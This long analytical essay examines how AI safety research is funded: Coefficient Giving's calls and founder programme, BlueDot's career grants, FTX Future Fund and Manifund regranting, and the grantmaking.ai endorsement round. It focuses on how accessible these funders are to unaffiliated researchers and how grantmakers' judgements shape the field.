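The call offered five types of grant. Three were for new academic labs or research organisations. Individuals could apply for the other two, which covered research expenses or a project lasting six months to two years, including the applicant's salary. Graduate students and people who had barely thought about the topics before could apply. Unaffiliated researchers did not need an introduction to get a first reading.

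But the list of subjects suited some of these researchers much better than others. Projects had to study large language models or produce insights that could plausibly transfer to them. A programmer with a clever experiment on models that fake good behaviour was well placed to apply. A theorist who needed only a salary and a laptop was quite likely to be working on one of the three subjects held to a higher bar.

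Each area had its own eligibility criteria. For a parallel call on AI governance, *Announcing Open Philanthropy’s AI governance and policy RFP* lists more general criteria: how the work would lead to a good outcome, track record, strategic judgement, risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Individuals could also apply to this call, but would usually find it harder than an institute to score well on track record and scale.

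### Three grantmakers and more than 200 grants

According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the call helped the organisation spend $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. It made more than 200 grants, averaging at most $785,000 each. These figures cover everything the technical team funded, including renewals and grants that staff initiated. Coefficient has not published how many people responded to the call, how many received funding or how many of those were unaffiliated.

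The public list of grants doesn't settle the matter either. Manifund counted 189 grants in Coefficient's entire AI fund for 2025, fewer than the letter appears to attribute to the technical team alone. Good Ventures lists one grant from the call, which gave Redwood Research $1.1 million for collaborations with external researchers. Some outsiders may therefore have benefited through an organisation rather than as grantees.

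Coefficient Giving's job advertisement from late 2025, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), confirms that independent researchers received some of the project grants and shows that the team had only three grantmakers. If they handled all of the year's grants, each made about 67. Working 1,800 hours a year on these grants alone, each grantmaker would have had 27 hours per grant, far more than the 36 minutes that an SFF evaluator might have for an application in 2026. The real figure must be lower, because the three also had to read the applications they rejected.

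They could not investigate every promising proposal, and the advertisement says they had to "aggressively triage" what they received. A rejection could therefore mean that the research was weak, that it was good but not a priority, or that nobody had time to assess it.

The team hoped to reopen the call, perhaps permanently, once it had more staff, but had not done so by 1 November 2026. The open calls that Manifund listed then were for training programmes, events and similar field-building work, so an unaffiliated technical researcher had no obvious way to apply to the largest funder.

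### The turn towards founders

In March 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September Coefficient was on track to commit nearly three times its 2025 total of $351 million. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. Besides the awards to Resolution and Redwood, it gave Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given Epoch in the previous four years.

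This is partly because Coefficient now starts more projects itself. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its work on AI governance, described the method in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). Staff identify a gap, recruit a founder for a project to fill it, and help the founder get started. Examples are the need for a credible scorecard for AI companies and for more specialised outside auditors.

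This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, at least at first, and Coefficient had to close a call for proposals to make time for it. Berger argues that new organisations can later absorb much more money. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year, and a grantmaker looking for a founder could otherwise use that time to handle dozens of small applications.

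Project Tailwind, which opened on 9 September 2026, is a public version of this search. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* asks for "philanthropic founders", entrepreneurs who care more about solving large problems than about profit. There is no deadline, and Manifund gives three funding levels:

- $200,000 to $2 million for the earliest stage
- $2 million to $20 million for the next
- $20 million to $200 million or more for projects ready to grow

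Even the lowest funding level starts well above what most individuals need, but a researcher willing to start an organisation can now apply using a form. Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or seem to have been written by AI.

Tailwind also pays for endorsements. It has talent scouts, offers a bounty for successful referrals, and holds pitch days and workshops. The bounty gives people a reason to look beyond their friends, since referring an excellent unknown founder earns them as much as referring a famous one. However, it may also encourage them to refer whoever they think Coefficient's staff are most likely to fund. SFF's Speculators face the same pressure to predict other people's preferences.

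### Career grants move to BlueDot

While its large grants were growing, Coefficient transferred its main programme for individuals, the career development and transition funding, to BlueDot. The transfer took place on 4 September 2026 and included a grant to support the work. The two organisations had evaluated applications together since May, with Coefficient making the final decisions.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, the old programme paid for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and periods of exploration. Applicants from any country could send a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, along with a budget and a CV. Coefficient aimed to review applications within six weeks and sometimes asked outside advisers for help.

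BlueDot is faster, but its rules are narrower. Its *Career Transition Grants* program generally excludes master's degrees and PhDs, requires full-time commitment, and cannot send money to 23 countries, including China and India.

Under these limits, BlueDot's career scheme would probably not have covered the grants of three people whom Coefficient presents as successes, unless it made an exception. Alexandra Souly used her grant for a master's degree at University College London and now tests advanced models at the UK AI Security Institute. Cecil Abungu's second grant supported a PhD at Cambridge. Robi Rahman, who studied part-time for four months and later worked at Epoch AI, might have got a smaller BlueDot grant instead. A fourth recipient, Bryce Cai, spent several months moving into the field and would have fitted the new rules well.

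Coefficient sometimes turned down promising people who had found equivalent funding elsewhere. BlueDot is more generous on this point and asks only that its money improve the transition, for example by letting someone start sooner or attempt something more ambitious.

The table compares Manifund's count on 1 November with BlueDot's own figures from later that month.

| Programme | Size of grant | By 1 November | By late November | Usual time to decide |
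|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 1,181 grants, $3.5M; average $3,000 | 1,362 grants, $4.3M; average $3,200 | 5 days |
| Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | 95 grants, $5.65M; average $59,500 | 84 grants, $5.3M; average $63,100 | About 2 weeks |
| Media Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | Not listed separately | 11 grants, $0.8M; average $73,000 | About 4 weeks |
| Seed Grants, for new projects and organisations | $20,000–$200,000 | No total published | 19 grants, $1.5M; average $79,000 | About 4 weeks |

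The number of career grants fell by 11, probably because BlueDot began counting its 11 media grants separately, though the dollar totals don't match exactly. In the 1 November figures, rapid grants were 93% of the awards but 38% of the money.

BlueDot added about 180 rapid grants in less than a month, or at least six a day. It can't be examining each one very closely, and it probably shouldn't, because ten hours of an employee's time at $60 an hour would add a fifth to the cost of a $3,000 grant.

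### Whether BlueDot favours its own graduates

BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* tells applicants that they are more likely to receive money if they have taken or taught a BlueDot course, or are active in the AI safety or biosecurity community. This could be a rule that staff apply or an observation about who tends to succeed, but in either case applicants without these ties should expect worse odds.

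The preference dates from the scheme's beginnings as a way to cover the costs of course projects, such as paying participants in an experiment. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects* limited the scheme to people currently taking or teaching a course, and grants typically did not pay for their time. The scheme later widened to include research, events and living costs. *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes the grants as small bets on talented people and says BlueDot approached some of them directly to suggest they apply.

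This is defensible for small sums. Staff have already seen how a course participant works, which is better evidence than a 15-minute form. A place on a course is also presumably easier for a newcomer to get than a recommendation from a well-known researcher. Still, a programme that trains people and then funds them may come to prefer those who share its view of the field. BlueDot could test this by publishing how often graduates and outsiders apply and succeed.

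Career grants are different, at least on paper. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* says that nobody needs to have taken a course to apply for any of its schemes, and the career programme's criteria don't mention one as an advantage. Staff look for these things:

- recent work that shows the person is already moving into the field, or strong work in another one
- clear thinking about what could go wrong with the plan
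- a believable connection to preventing catastrophes
- a real difference that the money would make

If an application is promising, staff may read a work sample, ask an expert, contact a reference or hold an interview, but only when the result could change their decision. A reference therefore probably matters most for someone whose work is hard to judge. BlueDot funds independent work as well as transitions into jobs, so it is one of the better options for someone starting out alone.

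Career grantees send short weekly progress updates and have regular calls with a staff member, which is much closer supervision than Coefficient's usual check every six months. This makes sense for people new to the field, though an experienced researcher might find it tiresome.

Coefficient's staff have become less important to newcomers since it handed the programme to BlueDot, but Coefficient's money has not. More than a third of the $71 million that BlueDot says it has raised in total came from a single Coefficient grant. Career changers have also lost a possible second opinion, because the two organisations used to run separate schemes.

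### How one funder's judgement shapes research

Coefficient says that its grantmakers have an outsized influence on technical AI safety and set incentives for the entire field. For the 2025 call, for example, staff drew up the list of research areas with their technical advisers and warned that it was biased towards subjects the evaluators knew. Researchers then had a financial reason to choose those subjects, especially the starred ones. Their results make the same subjects more familiar to the next group of evaluators, many of whom will have come from the research that Coefficient funded. A neglected idea could therefore stay neglected through several rounds even if nobody had found a flaw in it.

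It is unclear how strong this effect is. Researchers might have moved to experiments on language models anyway, because better models made such experiments more useful, which is the reason Coefficient Giving gives for expanding the work in 2025. In the call, Coefficient Giving also said it expected to fund some projects outside the 21 areas. Measuring the effect would require knowing which areas received the money and what applicants had planned to study before they read the list.

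The staff change their minds, and Coefficient's size makes those changes matter a great deal. In 2025 Coefficient set a high bar for wholly new approaches to aligning superintelligence. A year later it gave $160 million to Resolution for rigorous alignment research and was helping Tsimerman bring in mathematicians. These decisions may well be right, but a researcher who had switched to a starred topic to improve their chances would have relied on a list that was already going out of date.

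Berger is aware of part of the problem. He warned against thinking "we have all the answers" and treating grantees almost like subcontractors, and said he wanted staff to stay curious about what grantees know. That will be harder as more grants start with the staff's own plans.

The best argument for Coefficient's approach is that its staff know more than part-time evaluators do. They can follow a group for years, and they have private information about how earlier grants turned out. They have also made early grants that succeeded. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student-run side project with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It became MATS, which now trains around 100 researchers at a time. Berger picked this case because it went well, but it shows that paid staff at a large foundation can fund people with little reputation.

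Scott, a commenter on Muehlhauser's post who has sometimes been an SFF evaluator, doubted that so much expertise was necessary. He named five organisations, including MATS and the AI evaluator METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million. SFF's part-time evaluators move millions of dollars to such groups after a month or two of work. Scott argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

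Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may lack money for several reasons. It may want other donors besides Coefficient, or its next project may fall below Coefficient's bar. It may also have found a new use for money since its last grant, or be waiting for staff to investigate it. Sometimes he also knew something discouraging that SFF's evaluators might not. The first two reasons are good replies to Scott. The next two come close to supporting his point, because they mean that good work is going unfunded for lack of staff time, and quick decisions by part-time evaluators could relieve that shortage.

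Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which of these reasons applied to each organisation. That would prevent some mistakes, but SFF's evaluators might then defer to Coefficient, and a group that Coefficient had misjudged would lose its second chance at funding.

Hiring may narrow the range of opinion further. Muehlhauser named four people his team had hired at the start of their careers, to show that grantmakers don't need long experience. A reader pointed out that all the recent graduates among them had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Four people are too few to show much about the whole organisation, and they may have been the best candidates. But when staff find most grantees themselves, it matters whom they already know, and graduates of two universities are likely to know many of the same people.

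Rejected applicants get little guidance on what to change. The 2025 call invited some of them to revise and resubmit but didn't promise reasons to the rest. The three grantmakers could not have written detailed comments for everyone without making fewer grants. But a one-line reply that distinguished "not a priority" from "not convincing" would take a few seconds to write, and the researcher would know whether to improve the proposal or take it to another funder.

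## Regranting at the FTX Future Fund and Manifund

Regranting can ease a shortage of grantmakers, such as Coefficient's. Regrantors are usually researchers or founders with other jobs, and each decides alone how to spend a donor's money. The FTX Future Fund tried this with more than 100 regrantors in 2022, and Manifund has run a smaller and much more public version since 2023.

### Local knowledge and its limits

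Regrantors can know things about a researcher that a foundation's staff would struggle to find out. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) gives the example of Evan Hubinger, one of Manifund's first regrantors. Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland on the MATS training programme, so he had a good idea of what Hoogland could do before Hoogland's group, Timaeus, existed. Donors could see that Hubinger was an expert, but they could use what he knew about other people only by giving him a budget.

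Regrantors are also fast because they don't have to persuade a committee. Manifund says it can get money into a recipient's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant.

Manifund also argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible, since most people in a field know of a few excellent opportunities, and with a small budget they would fund only those. The argument weakens as budgets grow and regrantors run out of people they know well.

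Joel Becker became a Manifund regrantor in 2023. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he writes that he was unusually isolated that year and that the people he asked for grant ideas were not in the habit of looking for new ones. One of them suggested Greg Sadler, whom that person had already funded.

Regrantors may also fund their friends, and hardly anyone checks whether a grant is a good idea. The organisation holding the money mainly looks for legal problems and possible harm. The check for harm should catch some of the bad grants that a regrantor acting alone would make, if the reviewer understands the subject well enough to see the danger.

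### An open call, regrantors and staff at the Future Fund

The Future Fund gave away money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term future. When the Future Fund (2022) launched its regranting programme that February, it had invited 21 people and planned to give most of them budgets of between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend over about six months. By June there were over 100 regrantors, some with as little as $100,000, and at least 50 "grant recommenders", who had no budgets but whose suggestions got some deference.

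The Future Fund's June 2022 update compares this programme with an open call for applications and with grants found by the fund's own staff. Together the three had produced 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The averages below are the totals divided by the number of grants.

| | Open call | Regrantors | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 1,700 | No public form | No public form |
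| Grants and investments | 69 | 168 | 25 |
| Total | $26–27M | $31M | $73M |
| Average | ~$385,000 | ~$185,000 | ~$2.9M |
| Number under $50,000 | 6 | 110 | 3 |
| AI grants | 15, worth $5M | 60, worth $11M | 1, worth $5M |
| The fund's conclusion | Somewhat worse than expected | The most exciting of the three | About as expected |

The Future Fund's open call ran for three weeks and funded 69 applications, or 4% of the total. First reviewers gave a fifth of the applications at least 6 out of 10. The fund paid for 18% of that group, which accounted for about 60 of the awards. Applications that scored below 6 had less than a 1% chance. The staff still spent much of their time debating borderline cases. They thought the call took about twice as long as it should have, and that their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour.

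The Future Fund team had also hoped for applications from technology founders outside the field, but was disappointed that most of the good ones came from people already working on these subjects or in effective altruism. One reader pointed out that three weeks gives an outsider with a full-time job very little time to develop an idea. Another, who followed both effective altruism and Bankman-Fried online, first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed. Because the call was short and thinly advertised, the result is weak evidence about whether outsiders have good proposals.

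Regranting did better on most of the fund's own measures. The staff would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, and the programme took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. One regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm. The fund's AI safety examples included $42,600 to Andi Peng for salary and computing and $37,500 to Thomas Kwa for research.

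Most grants were small, but eleven grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million of the $31 million, including $5 million for Ought, the nonprofit that Mowshowitz had been unsure about in SFF's 2021 round. The 110 smallest shared about $2 million. The fund reported that about 80% of the money went to projects it would probably have been happy to support without deferring much to the regrantor. This is reassuring about the large grants, but the 110 smallest received only about 6% of the money, so the staff could have disliked all of them without changing the figure much.

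The comparison also makes regranting look better than it should. The fund's figure for time saved covers only its own team, not the hours that regrantors spent. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, so the programme had far fewer independent judges than its size implied. The fund paid regrantors partly by how much they granted, and unspent budgets expired after six months. Both rules gave regrantors a reason to fund weaker projects.

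The staff had expected their own 25 grants to be good but mostly fundable elsewhere, and they later thought they had been roughly right. The two largest were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and about $14 million to CEA, both of which other large funders already knew well.

The fund kept its regrantors' names private. Readers of the June update mostly approved, because a public list would bring regrantors a flood of requests and let applicants tailor proposals to one person's known tastes. One reader knew someone who had quit grantmaking partly because of the flattery. The same reader acknowledged that secrecy could hide favouritism, but thought the open call had made up for this by giving strangers another way to apply. But the fund had no plans to repeat the open call in the next few months, which left unknown researchers with no form to fill in and no way to find out whom to approach.

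The fund had partly randomised who became a regrantor and who became a recommender, which made a better test possible. One reader suggested assessing both successful and rejected applications a few years later. The fund planned its own systematic review after the six-month trial ended in the autumn, but it no longer existed by November.

### Promised grants and repayments after November 2022

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned that week and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Future Fund*, the fund made grants worth around $100 million in its lifetime. That is less than the $132 million it had reported by June, and unpaid promises may explain part of the difference.

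People who had already been paid were also at risk, because the bankrupt company could reclaim recent payments for its creditors. Recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August. Effective Ventures, the charity group that then housed CEA, agreed in late 2023 to pay back about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A large charity can negotiate and spread such a loss over time, but a researcher who has already spent a grant on rent may be unable to repay even a small claim.

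Effective Ventures hired a law firm to investigate its links with FTX, and the firm found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. They may still have been far too trusting. Most of them had little besides Bankman-Fried's reputation to go on. His fund screened grantees for risks and conflicts of interest, but grantees could not inspect the accounts of a private exchange.

Some people worried about being tied so closely to one company. In May 2022, in the discussion of *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked whether it had been a mistake to put "FTX" so prominently in the fund's name. Bankman-Fried had just commented that he was proud of the team, and readers upvoted his comment more than Wildeford's question. The votes are only weak evidence of how the community regarded him, but they are consistent with people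 trusting him as a donor because others did.

The collapse also exposed a limit to regranting. More than 100 people could make separate decisions, which protected the fund against any one person's poor judgement of projects. But all their budgets came from the same fortune, so the regrantors all lost their budgets at once.

### Manifund's public version

Manifund cites the Future Fund's programme and SFF's Speculation Grants among its models. Unlike the Future Fund, it publishes who funded each proposal, how much they gave and usually why. A regrantor can write a proposal on someone else's behalf. At the 2023 launch, Manifund expected most regrants to begin with a conversation between the regrantor and the recipient.

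Its payment process has three steps, according to Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*, a guide from the registered charity behind the platform:

1. A regrantor or donor recommends a grant.
2. The recipient signs an agreement to use the money for charitable purposes and stay out of election campaigns. Nearly all recipients also agree not to lobby for legislation.
3. Manifund checks that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits its mission.

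Manifund can veto any grant but expects to defer to its regrantors often. Regrantors may sometimes fund projects they advise or are otherwise involved in, but these projects face a stricter review. They generally can't pay their own salaries. These rules prevent the most blatant self-dealing, but Manifund relies on disclosure for many other conflicts of interest. Kidd, for example, runs MATS and advises several other AI safety groups. When he funded a study of how much good AI safety organisations do, he listed his positions and paid for only part of the project, partly to limit his conflict of interest.

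Roughly $6 million passed through Manifund in 2025, and $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026. Regrantors directed only a minority of this money. They gave $2 million in the programme's 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Other money came from funds such as AISTOF and from ordinary donors.

Donors pay into a regrantor's account before the regrantor makes grants, so a recipient doesn't depend on a donor keeping a promise. This protects against one of the failures at FTX, though perhaps not against a court reclaiming money that a fraudulent donor gave.

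### $26,402 for Theia Vogel

Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, builds free tools for experimenting with language models. One of them creates steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. In November 2025, Vogel had this work as a side project and wanted to spend more time on it. The proposal, Manifund's *Fund thebes' model tinkering*, offered something at each level of funding:

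- $5,000 would pay for a tutorial and basic software for model diff amplification, which exaggerates the differences between two versions of a model so that they are easier to study.
- $10,000 would add an attempt at a faster version.
- $20,000 or more would go towards better tools for steering vectors, then open-ended research and writing.

Vogel expected the work to take one to two months at the minimum and 6 to 12 months with much more money.

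Becker asked Vogel to apply after a colleague, Charles Foster, recommended Vogel. Becker first gave $10,000, twice the minimum, and soon added $7,500. Vogel said applying would not have seemed possible if Becker hadn't got in touch.

Becker's public reasons were about people's beliefs more than the software. He wanted to give small grants to skilled "model tinkerers who are AI risk skeptics" so they could take time off work to do research and write about it. He hoped people on both sides of the argument would read the results and form more accurate views. A funder that mostly asks AI safety researchers whom to support might never have considered a sceptic, so the grant is a good argument for letting one person follow an unusual idea. But Becker did not say how he would tell whether readers' views had become more accurate, and he relied heavily on Foster's opinion.

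Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder, had seen Vogel's work before. He approved the project and gave $2,500 from his own regranting budget. A $5,000 donation and six smaller ones brought the total to $26,402, which Manifund credited to Vogel's cash balance. The last step was for Vogel to withdraw the money, but he had not withdrawn any of it about two months after the final donation.

Vogel had no institution but had a substantial public record. One blog post on steering vectors received 65,000 clicks, and another, on why models behave strangely when asked for a seahorse emoji, received 145,000. Vogel had also completed an earlier $5,000 grant. This record probably helped Foster and Chen learn about the work. They would have had much more trouble finding a researcher with equally good ideas and nothing online.

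### Where the regrantors' money went

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants to 88 projects in the 2025 cycle. Fourteen regrantors made these grants, but about 40% of the money came from Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind and gave about $450,000, and Becker, who gave about $351,000. Ryan Kidd of MATS made the most grants, 38, averaging under $6,000 each. Several of his grants paid for people to attend or present at a conference, which larger funders would hardly consider worth the paperwork.

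Much of the money went to groups that were already well known. Forethought, which studies how the world should handle superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors, nearly a fifth of the total. Lightcone Infrastructure received $135,000 from four. Manifund advises against grants to organisations that have already raised more than $1 million, because other funders should know about them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, had wanted to fund individuals studying AI systems that deceive their developers, but he gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, because he thought its conference venue was worth supporting. Regrantors may know many good individuals, but finding and assessing one takes longer than donating to an organisation they already admire.

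Their written reasons also show that regrantors, who decide independently, often rely on other people's judgement. Thomas Larsen backed research on how AI systems might cooperate without communicating after asking several people he trusted and hearing only praise. Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, and described his view as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Asking better-informed people is sensible, and the written reasons let outsiders see when it happened. But this reliance means the 14 regrantors may give an applicant fewer than 14 separate chances of funding.

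Regrantors come from a fairly small circle. Several of the 2025 regrantors, including Hobbhahn, had previously received Manifund grants, and Manifund regards a budget as partly a reward for good past work. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a list for 2026, includes Matt Putz and Sydney von Arx. Putz works at METR, as does Becker, and von Arx worked there until recently. People who have done well are likely to recognise good work, which is a reason to choose them, but regrantors recruited mainly from a network's own successes will have trouble noticing what the network has missed.

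Manifund has sometimes chosen less connected people as regrantors, including Becker in 2023, two years before he joined METR. Regrantors can now also give their own money, while Manifund handles the agreements and payments. By mid-2026, the researcher Leo Gao had made ten grants of $10,000 this way, mostly for technical AI safety, and had asked for unusual ideas that other funders might avoid. Three regrantors were also the initial reviewers for grantmaking.ai, a 2026 round with public endorsements.

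The early grants include some impressive successes. Joseph Bloom had been an independent researcher for six months when he received $25,000 in 2023. The money paid for six more months, during which he released a widely used library for studying the inner workings of models. He now leads model transparency work at the UK AI Security Institute. Manifund calculates that its $143,000 for Timaeus would have grown 53-fold if it had been an investment, to $7.6 million, which is more than its regrantors have given in total. But the calculation treats Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, which Timaeus joined, like a rise in a company's share price. It shows that Timaeus later attracted money but doesn't measure how much good the research did.

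### The Falcon Fund

In April 2026, Manifund set up the Falcon Fund under one of its regrantors, Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and large donor. He takes no salary and makes the grant decisions alone. The fund promises to answer applicants in under a week, make grants of $25,000 to $150,000, and publish its reasons.

The Falcon Fund is for animal welfare, although it appears in Manifund's list of AI safety funding. It is especially interested in how advanced AI might affect animals, and its suggested projects include testing whether AI models would help people harm animals. An unaffiliated researcher could apply with a project like that, but the fund is a poor fit for someone working on how to control AI systems.

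The fund hoped to raise $2 million by mid-May. A renewed call on 29 September offered $500,000, by which time the fund had made five grants totaling $140,000. On 1 November, its page listed 17 proposals and $272,000 in contributions. Abramovitch runs the fund alone, so its speed and choice of projects depend on him. He planned to approach promising people himself more than wait for applications. His wide network should make this easier, but people outside it will still need him to read their proposals.

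### Does a first donation attract others?

Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes how Hubinger funded Timaeus's first proposal, after which Kidd and another regrantor, Rachel Weinberg, added money because of his donation and endorsement. Hoogland is "pretty sure" that this public support later helped Timaeus win $500,000 from SFF. He was in a good position to know what other funders asked about, though he can't know what they would have done without that support. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got the later money anyway.

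Hubinger's and Kidd's donations were also less independent than they look. Hoogland had taken part in MATS, which Kidd helps to run, so Kidd had his own reasons to think well of him. Two well-known researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, had endorsed the research too. The MATS connection or the endorsements could have led to several donations in a row.

In another of Manifund's examples, Gavin Leech asked for at least $8,000 to write a survey of AI safety research, and Nanda and Kidd quickly gave $9,000. Matt Putz, then at Open Philanthropy, learned about the project from a forum post by Manifund, and Open Philanthropy gave $5,000. Publicity may have mattered more to Open Philanthropy's grant than Nanda's and Kidd's approval. Nanda has since been less sure that the grant he and Kidd made was particularly good.

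The order of donations is public, so Vogel's project can be compared with one by Krishna Patel, an Anthropic Fellow. She wanted $150,000 of computing to test whether dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, can be confined to a part of a model that developers can switch off.

| | Vogel | Patel |
|---|---|---|
| First donor | $17,500 from Becker, in two parts | $24,110 from Abramovitch |
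| Next | $2,500 | Two donations of $2,500 |
| Then | $5,000 | $120,890 |
| Smaller donations | $1,402 | None |
| Total | $26,402 | $150,000 |
| Share given after the first donor | 34% | 84% |

After a call of about 45 minutes, Abramovitch gave Patel everything left in his account. In Manifund's *Expanding proven isolation techniques to high-risk capability domains*, he praised how clearly she explained the work, said he had no major reservations and hoped that others would supply the rest. His support may have persuaded the last donor, who brought the total to exactly $150,000. But that donor may have already decided to fund Patel because her mentor was Alec Radford, who had led some of the best-known work at OpenAI. The donor would have given the exact amount missing in either case.

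The 88 projects in the 2025 cycle show the same difficulty on a larger scale. The 25 with more than one regrantor received an average of about $51,000 from regrantors, compared with $11,000 for the other 63. Part of this gap exists because each additional donor adds money. Established organisations also tend to ask for more and have more supporters. For nine of the 25, the only other regrantor was Chen, who also approves projects for Manifund and often adds a small donation when he does.

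A first donation can even make later ones smaller, so that a successful endorsement looks in the records like one that nobody followed. For example, Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship because he wanted to fund it fully, which left other donors little reason to add much.

Manifund's data can show who gave first and what followed, but not whether the first donation caused the rest. A fairer comparison would include the site's unfunded proposals and match similar projects with and without an early donor, though the donor may have noticed some quality that the matching missed. Manifund could get a much clearer answer by randomly selecting some eligible proposals to receive a small donation from a named regrantor, then checking whether they later raised more than the others.

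## grantmaking.ai: a 2026 round with public endorsements

In July 2026 the website grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 projects in a round where anyone could read most of the applications, comment on them and endorse them. Manifund's regrantors already explained their choices in public, but this round also asked for the opinions of people who had no grant money to award, and promised money to the best commenters. No other round in the field has tried so directly to use community endorsement to choose projects.

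### How the round worked

Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor, paid for the round and assembled the team. Matt Brooks and Melissa Samworth built the site, Austin Chen advised them, and Manifund handled the payments. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, published before the launch, the team complained that experienced grantmakers' real opinions stay in "private conversations that never reach new funders". They wanted a public database where a new donor with $500,000 could quickly find about 15 projects that still needed money and that several trusted people thought were excellent.

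The team set out the terms on 29 June in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*. Grants would be between $5,000 and $50,000, for work that reduces existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Individuals could apply without a legal entity, and people changing careers or exploring a new subject could apply on the strength of earlier work. Applications sent by 13 July had priority, and the team aimed to decide on every application by 28 July. According to Manifund, grantees had to post public updates every quarter.

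Three reviewers assessed the applications: Ryan Kidd of MATS, the trader Marcus Abramovitch, and Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research group Arb Research. Leech told applicants that his interests included critiques, "critiques of critiques" and "weird maybe-cool ideas". The reviewers came from one fairly small circle. All three are also Manifund regrantors, and Kidd and Leech had both already given money to Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers.

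The team set aside $100,000 of the budget for the top commenters to regrant. An unknown person could earn a grantmaking budget by judging proposals well in public, which is an inexpensive way to find new grantmakers in a field that has too few. But commenters who wanted a budget also had a reason to write what the organisers would admire. Some commenters may also have been applicants, and because applicants were competing for a fixed $1 million, each gained a little when a rival looked worse.

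Anyone could apply to grantmaking.ai, and endorsements came afterwards, whereas FAR AI required a private endorsement before a researcher could apply. FAR AI had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give to academics and independent researchers. It explained in *Grantmaking* that it could consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it had too little capacity to evaluate others. It planned public calls later.

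### 33 grants from 581 applications

The table follows the applications through the round, using the totals that Manifund reports.

| Stage | Applications | Share of all applications | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 581 | 100% | |
| Left after screening removed 143 | 438 | 75% | 75% |
| Endorsed by reviewers | 91 | 16% | 21% |
| Funded | 33 | 5.7% | 36% |

The 36% figure is based on the assumption that every funded project had a reviewer's endorsement. This seems likely for nearly all of them, though a commenter with a regranting budget might have funded a project that no reviewer endorsed.

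A success rate of 5.7% is low compared with the Long-Term Future Fund's 19% in 2023–24, but ordinary for a widely advertised call with a short form. The Future Fund's open call in 2022 funded 4% of applications. ACX Grants, the blog Astral Codex Ten's grant programme, which covers many subjects besides AI, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025, or 6.4%. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the organisers told the 612 rejected applicants that many of them had great ideas, and that the reason for rejection was sometimes a conflict of interest, too little money, or too little time to evaluate an idea in enough depth.

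Money seems to have been a limit at grantmaking.ai as well. Reviewers endorsed about 58 projects that got nothing, and funding them at the average grant of $30,303 would have cost another $1.76 million. Yet at the launch, one of the organisers said there seemed to be too much funding and too few great applicants. The organiser was replying to a volunteer with a full-time job, who had written that $5,000 would do little for them and asked whether donors could pledge money on condition that others pledged enough for them to quit. The organiser advised them to ask for the minimum they needed, for example $30,000 for six months. Perhaps the 58 projects were good without being great, but if reviewers endorse projects they don't think should be funded, their endorsements are of limited use to a new donor.

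$1 million across 581 applications is about $1,700 each. For an average applicant, that easily justifies an afternoon's work but not a week's. The team kept the form simple and let people paste in an application they had already written for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was sensible because more than nine in ten applicants would get nothing.

The three reviewers had roughly a month to read the 438 applications that passed screening, and all three had other work. Spending 15 minutes on each application would take about 110 hours, or 37 hours per reviewer if they divided them up. With so little time, a recognisable name or an enthusiastic comment saves reviewers a lot of effort.

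### What the two kinds of endorsement were worth

The reviewers' endorsements were closely tied to funding. If all 33 grantees had an endorsement, an endorsed project had a 36% chance of a grant and any other project had none. If three of the 33 lacked one, the chances were 33% for endorsed projects and just under 1% for the rest. Neither case shows that endorsement caused funding, because the reviewers who endorsed projects also helped decide which ones to fund, so their endorsements mostly recorded an earlier stage of the same judgement.

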